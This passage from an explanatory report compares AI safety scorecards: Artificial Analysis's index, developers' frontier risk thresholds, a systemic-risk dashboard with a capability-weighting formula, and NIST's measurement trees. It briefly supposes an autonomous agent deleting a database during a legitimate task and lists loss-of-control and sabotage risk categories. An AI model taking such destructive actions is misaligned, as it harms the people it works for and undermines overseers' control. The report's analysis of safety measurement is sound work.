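The Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and attacks on computer systems. For now, it omits bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It also leaves deception and malicious use of software tools for later versions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't delete a database while doing a legitimate task. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between models, with the worst results among open models.

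The comparison between open and closed models also depends on the test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without separate safety filters. This setup is realistic for a determined attacker, who could download an open model and leave the filters off, but it may underrate an open model that a company runs behind good filters.

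Artificial Analysis leaves capability out of its safety score and measures it in a separate Intelligence Index, so high intelligence can't make up for poor safety. It plots models' safety scores and refusal rates against the Intelligence Index, which lets buyers look for models that do well on both intelligence and safety. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also launched a Cyber Index, which measures how well agents find and fix security flaws. A model that is good at finding flaws scores higher on the Cyber Index but loses points on the safety index if it uses similar skill to help an attacker.

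### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Leading developers' own frameworks set thresholds for separate categories of risk rather than averaging across them, and crossing a threshold in one category can trigger restrictions by itself. The Future of Life Institute lists the versions described here as current on 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Main risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage; automated research |
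| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research and misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological; loss of control |
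| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control |

In these frameworks, a strength often triggers the need for stronger safeguards. A model that becomes good enough at biology to help someone build a weapon needs them, however honest or reliable it is. NDTV reports that in April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic considered Mythos its best-aligned model to date.

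Cyberattacks are missing from the categories for which Anthropic's scaling policy sets thresholds, although a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, does include them.

Developers also disagree about how bad a failure must be to count. Anthropic's compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 100 people would meet Anthropic's standard but not OpenAI's.

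These vetoes are weaker than they look. A veto that the developer can relax when it becomes inconvenient protects outsiders little more than an average does. The institute's reviewers found that developers rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so it is unclear what evidence would trigger them. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own Safety Advisory Group. Nong told Krishan that Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally if it crossed certain thresholds, but now promises only to consider a pause if competitors do the same. Google DeepMind and Meta, she said, dropped similar promises entirely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

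### A dashboard with adjustable settings

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets readers change how the scores are combined. Its Systemic Risk Index, which is independent of EU regulators, covers the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They scored each item in several altered forms to make it harder for models to rely on memorised answers. Four of these forms change details such as wording or framing, and another places the request in a simulated workplace.

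Readers can combine the results in two ways. The "average" setting averages a model's scores across every altered form of an item. The "worst-case" setting takes the model's lowest score on each item and averages those across items. The worst-case setting lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points, so many models that usually behave well can fail when the same request takes a different form.

Even the worst-case score is an average across items, so good results can offset a severe failure. If a model's lowest score is 0 on one item in ten and 100 on the rest, its worst-case score is 90. Some of the drop may come from the altered questions, because a person who checked a sample judged that only 83% still tested the original harm.

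A slider controls how much capability affects the score:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and w is the weight on capability. Unlike Keeney and Raiffa's formulas, this one lowers the score as capability rises, because a more capable model can do more damage.

Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 for safety and 20 for capability. The first model leads by 80 to 60 when w is 0, but loses by 57 to 69 when w is 0.5. The order changes when w is about 0.29.

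The formula can also give an unsafe model a combined score higher than its safety score. This happens whenever 100 − c is larger than s. For example, a model with 20 for safety and 60 for capability has a combined score of 28 when w is 0.5. Since the dashboard turns scores into letter grades with fixed boundaries, including capability could raise the grade of a model that is both capable and unsafe. When the slider sets w to 1, behaviour no longer counts and the least capable model ranks first.

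The dashboard's results partly differ from the Future of Life Institute's. In one view that Emmerson and colleagues published, Anthropic and OpenAI again come first and second, but xAI is third and Meta seventh, whereas the institute ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh. Emmerson and colleagues score models' responses to test questions, while the institute's reviewers also considered real incidents and how each company governs itself.

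Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and because the answers were self-reported, real understanding may have been lower. Being able to adjust the settings is not enough for readers to understand a score's limits.

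### Scores in the form of a tree

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to measure how well an AI system keeps working across real situations and users' expectations. Its score is a whole tree of results rather than a single overall number. The raw answers from testers and users are at the bottom, and each branch summarises the results below it.

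In NIST's worked example, a system has a bias risk of 0.454 in ordinary use by members of the public and 0.838 when testers deliberately try to provoke failures. NIST uses the higher figure, where an average would have given 0.646. The example also has scores of 0.333 for validity and reliability, 0.35 for safety and 0.6 for accessibility. NIST displays the four results together at the top level instead of combining them. A severe failure in any of the four therefore remains visible, although averages at lower levels can still hide one.

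*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics of such measurement trees. Each branch can have its own rule, such as an average, a maximum or a written summary. If two systems have trees of the same shape with the same rules, one ranks above the other only if it does at least as well at every point and better at one or more. Otherwise neither ranks above the other, so systems A, B and C would remain unranked.

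A tree's shape can act as a hidden set of weights, so using a tree doesn't remove value choices. Greenberg and colleagues show this by grouping the values 1, 3, 2 and 2 in two ways, averaging each group and then averaging the group results. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 2 gives 2.00. Putting 1 in its own group and the other three values together gives 1.67, because the 1 then counts for half of the final score.

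Greenberg and colleagues say that trees are currently better for describing AI models than for comparing them, partly because no advanced methods exist for showing uncertainty in a tree. A hospital could use a tree to find where a system is weak, but it would need another rule to choose between systems with different weaknesses.

### Should a scorecard publish one number?

The main argument for a total score is that buyers and regulators have to make a decision. Readers who get only separate scores will combine them in their heads, and research on hiring suggests that they will do so less consistently than a formula would. A total also attracts attention, because a single grade fits in a headline. This helps the Future of Life Institute, which wants to make companies' practices comparable so that reputational pressure pushes them to improve.

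Critics reply that a total hides value choices. The institute weights its six domains equally, so a plan for controlling superhuman AI counts as much as information sharing, which includes whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Some readers would reject that weighting if they saw it. A total can also lead people to describe a company in ways the evidence doesn't support. Krishan calls Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts, although the experts gave it a C+ and found its plans for existential safety inadequate. As with the AGI score, readers need the profile of domain scores to see the weakness that the total obscures.

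These arguments are compatible if the publisher provides the separate scores, the rule for combining them, and a test of how the ranking changes when the weights change. For systems A, B and C, let safety have a weight of w in a weighted arithmetic average, and each of the three capabilities a weight of (1 − w)/3.

| Weight on safety | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 23% | A |
| 23% to 60% | C |
| Above 60% | B |

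A buyer needs only a range of weights to use this table. For example, someone who thinks safety should count for a third to a half of the total can choose C.

The same test on the institute's published grades suggests that only part of its ranking is solid. Anthropic had the highest score in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly ahead. If the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally, Anthropic would stay first unless risk assessment counted for more than half of the total. Meta's fourth place is less secure. It scored higher than Alibaba Cloud overall but lower on current harms, and Alibaba Cloud would overtake it if that domain's weight rose from 17% to roughly 40%. The exact weight depends on the unrounded domain scores.

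Publishers could let readers choose the weights, as Emmerson and colleagues do for capability. That suits a buyer with unusual needs, but it lets a vendor advertise whichever weights favour its product. A default rule chosen before the results are known makes such selective advertising easier to spot.

Publishers should test different weights and also show the ranking under a different kind of rule. For instance, no plausible change in the weights removes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but ranking companies by their lowest grade does. Where a failure could rule out a use altogether, the two-stage rule of vetoes followed by a composite score is a better comparison.
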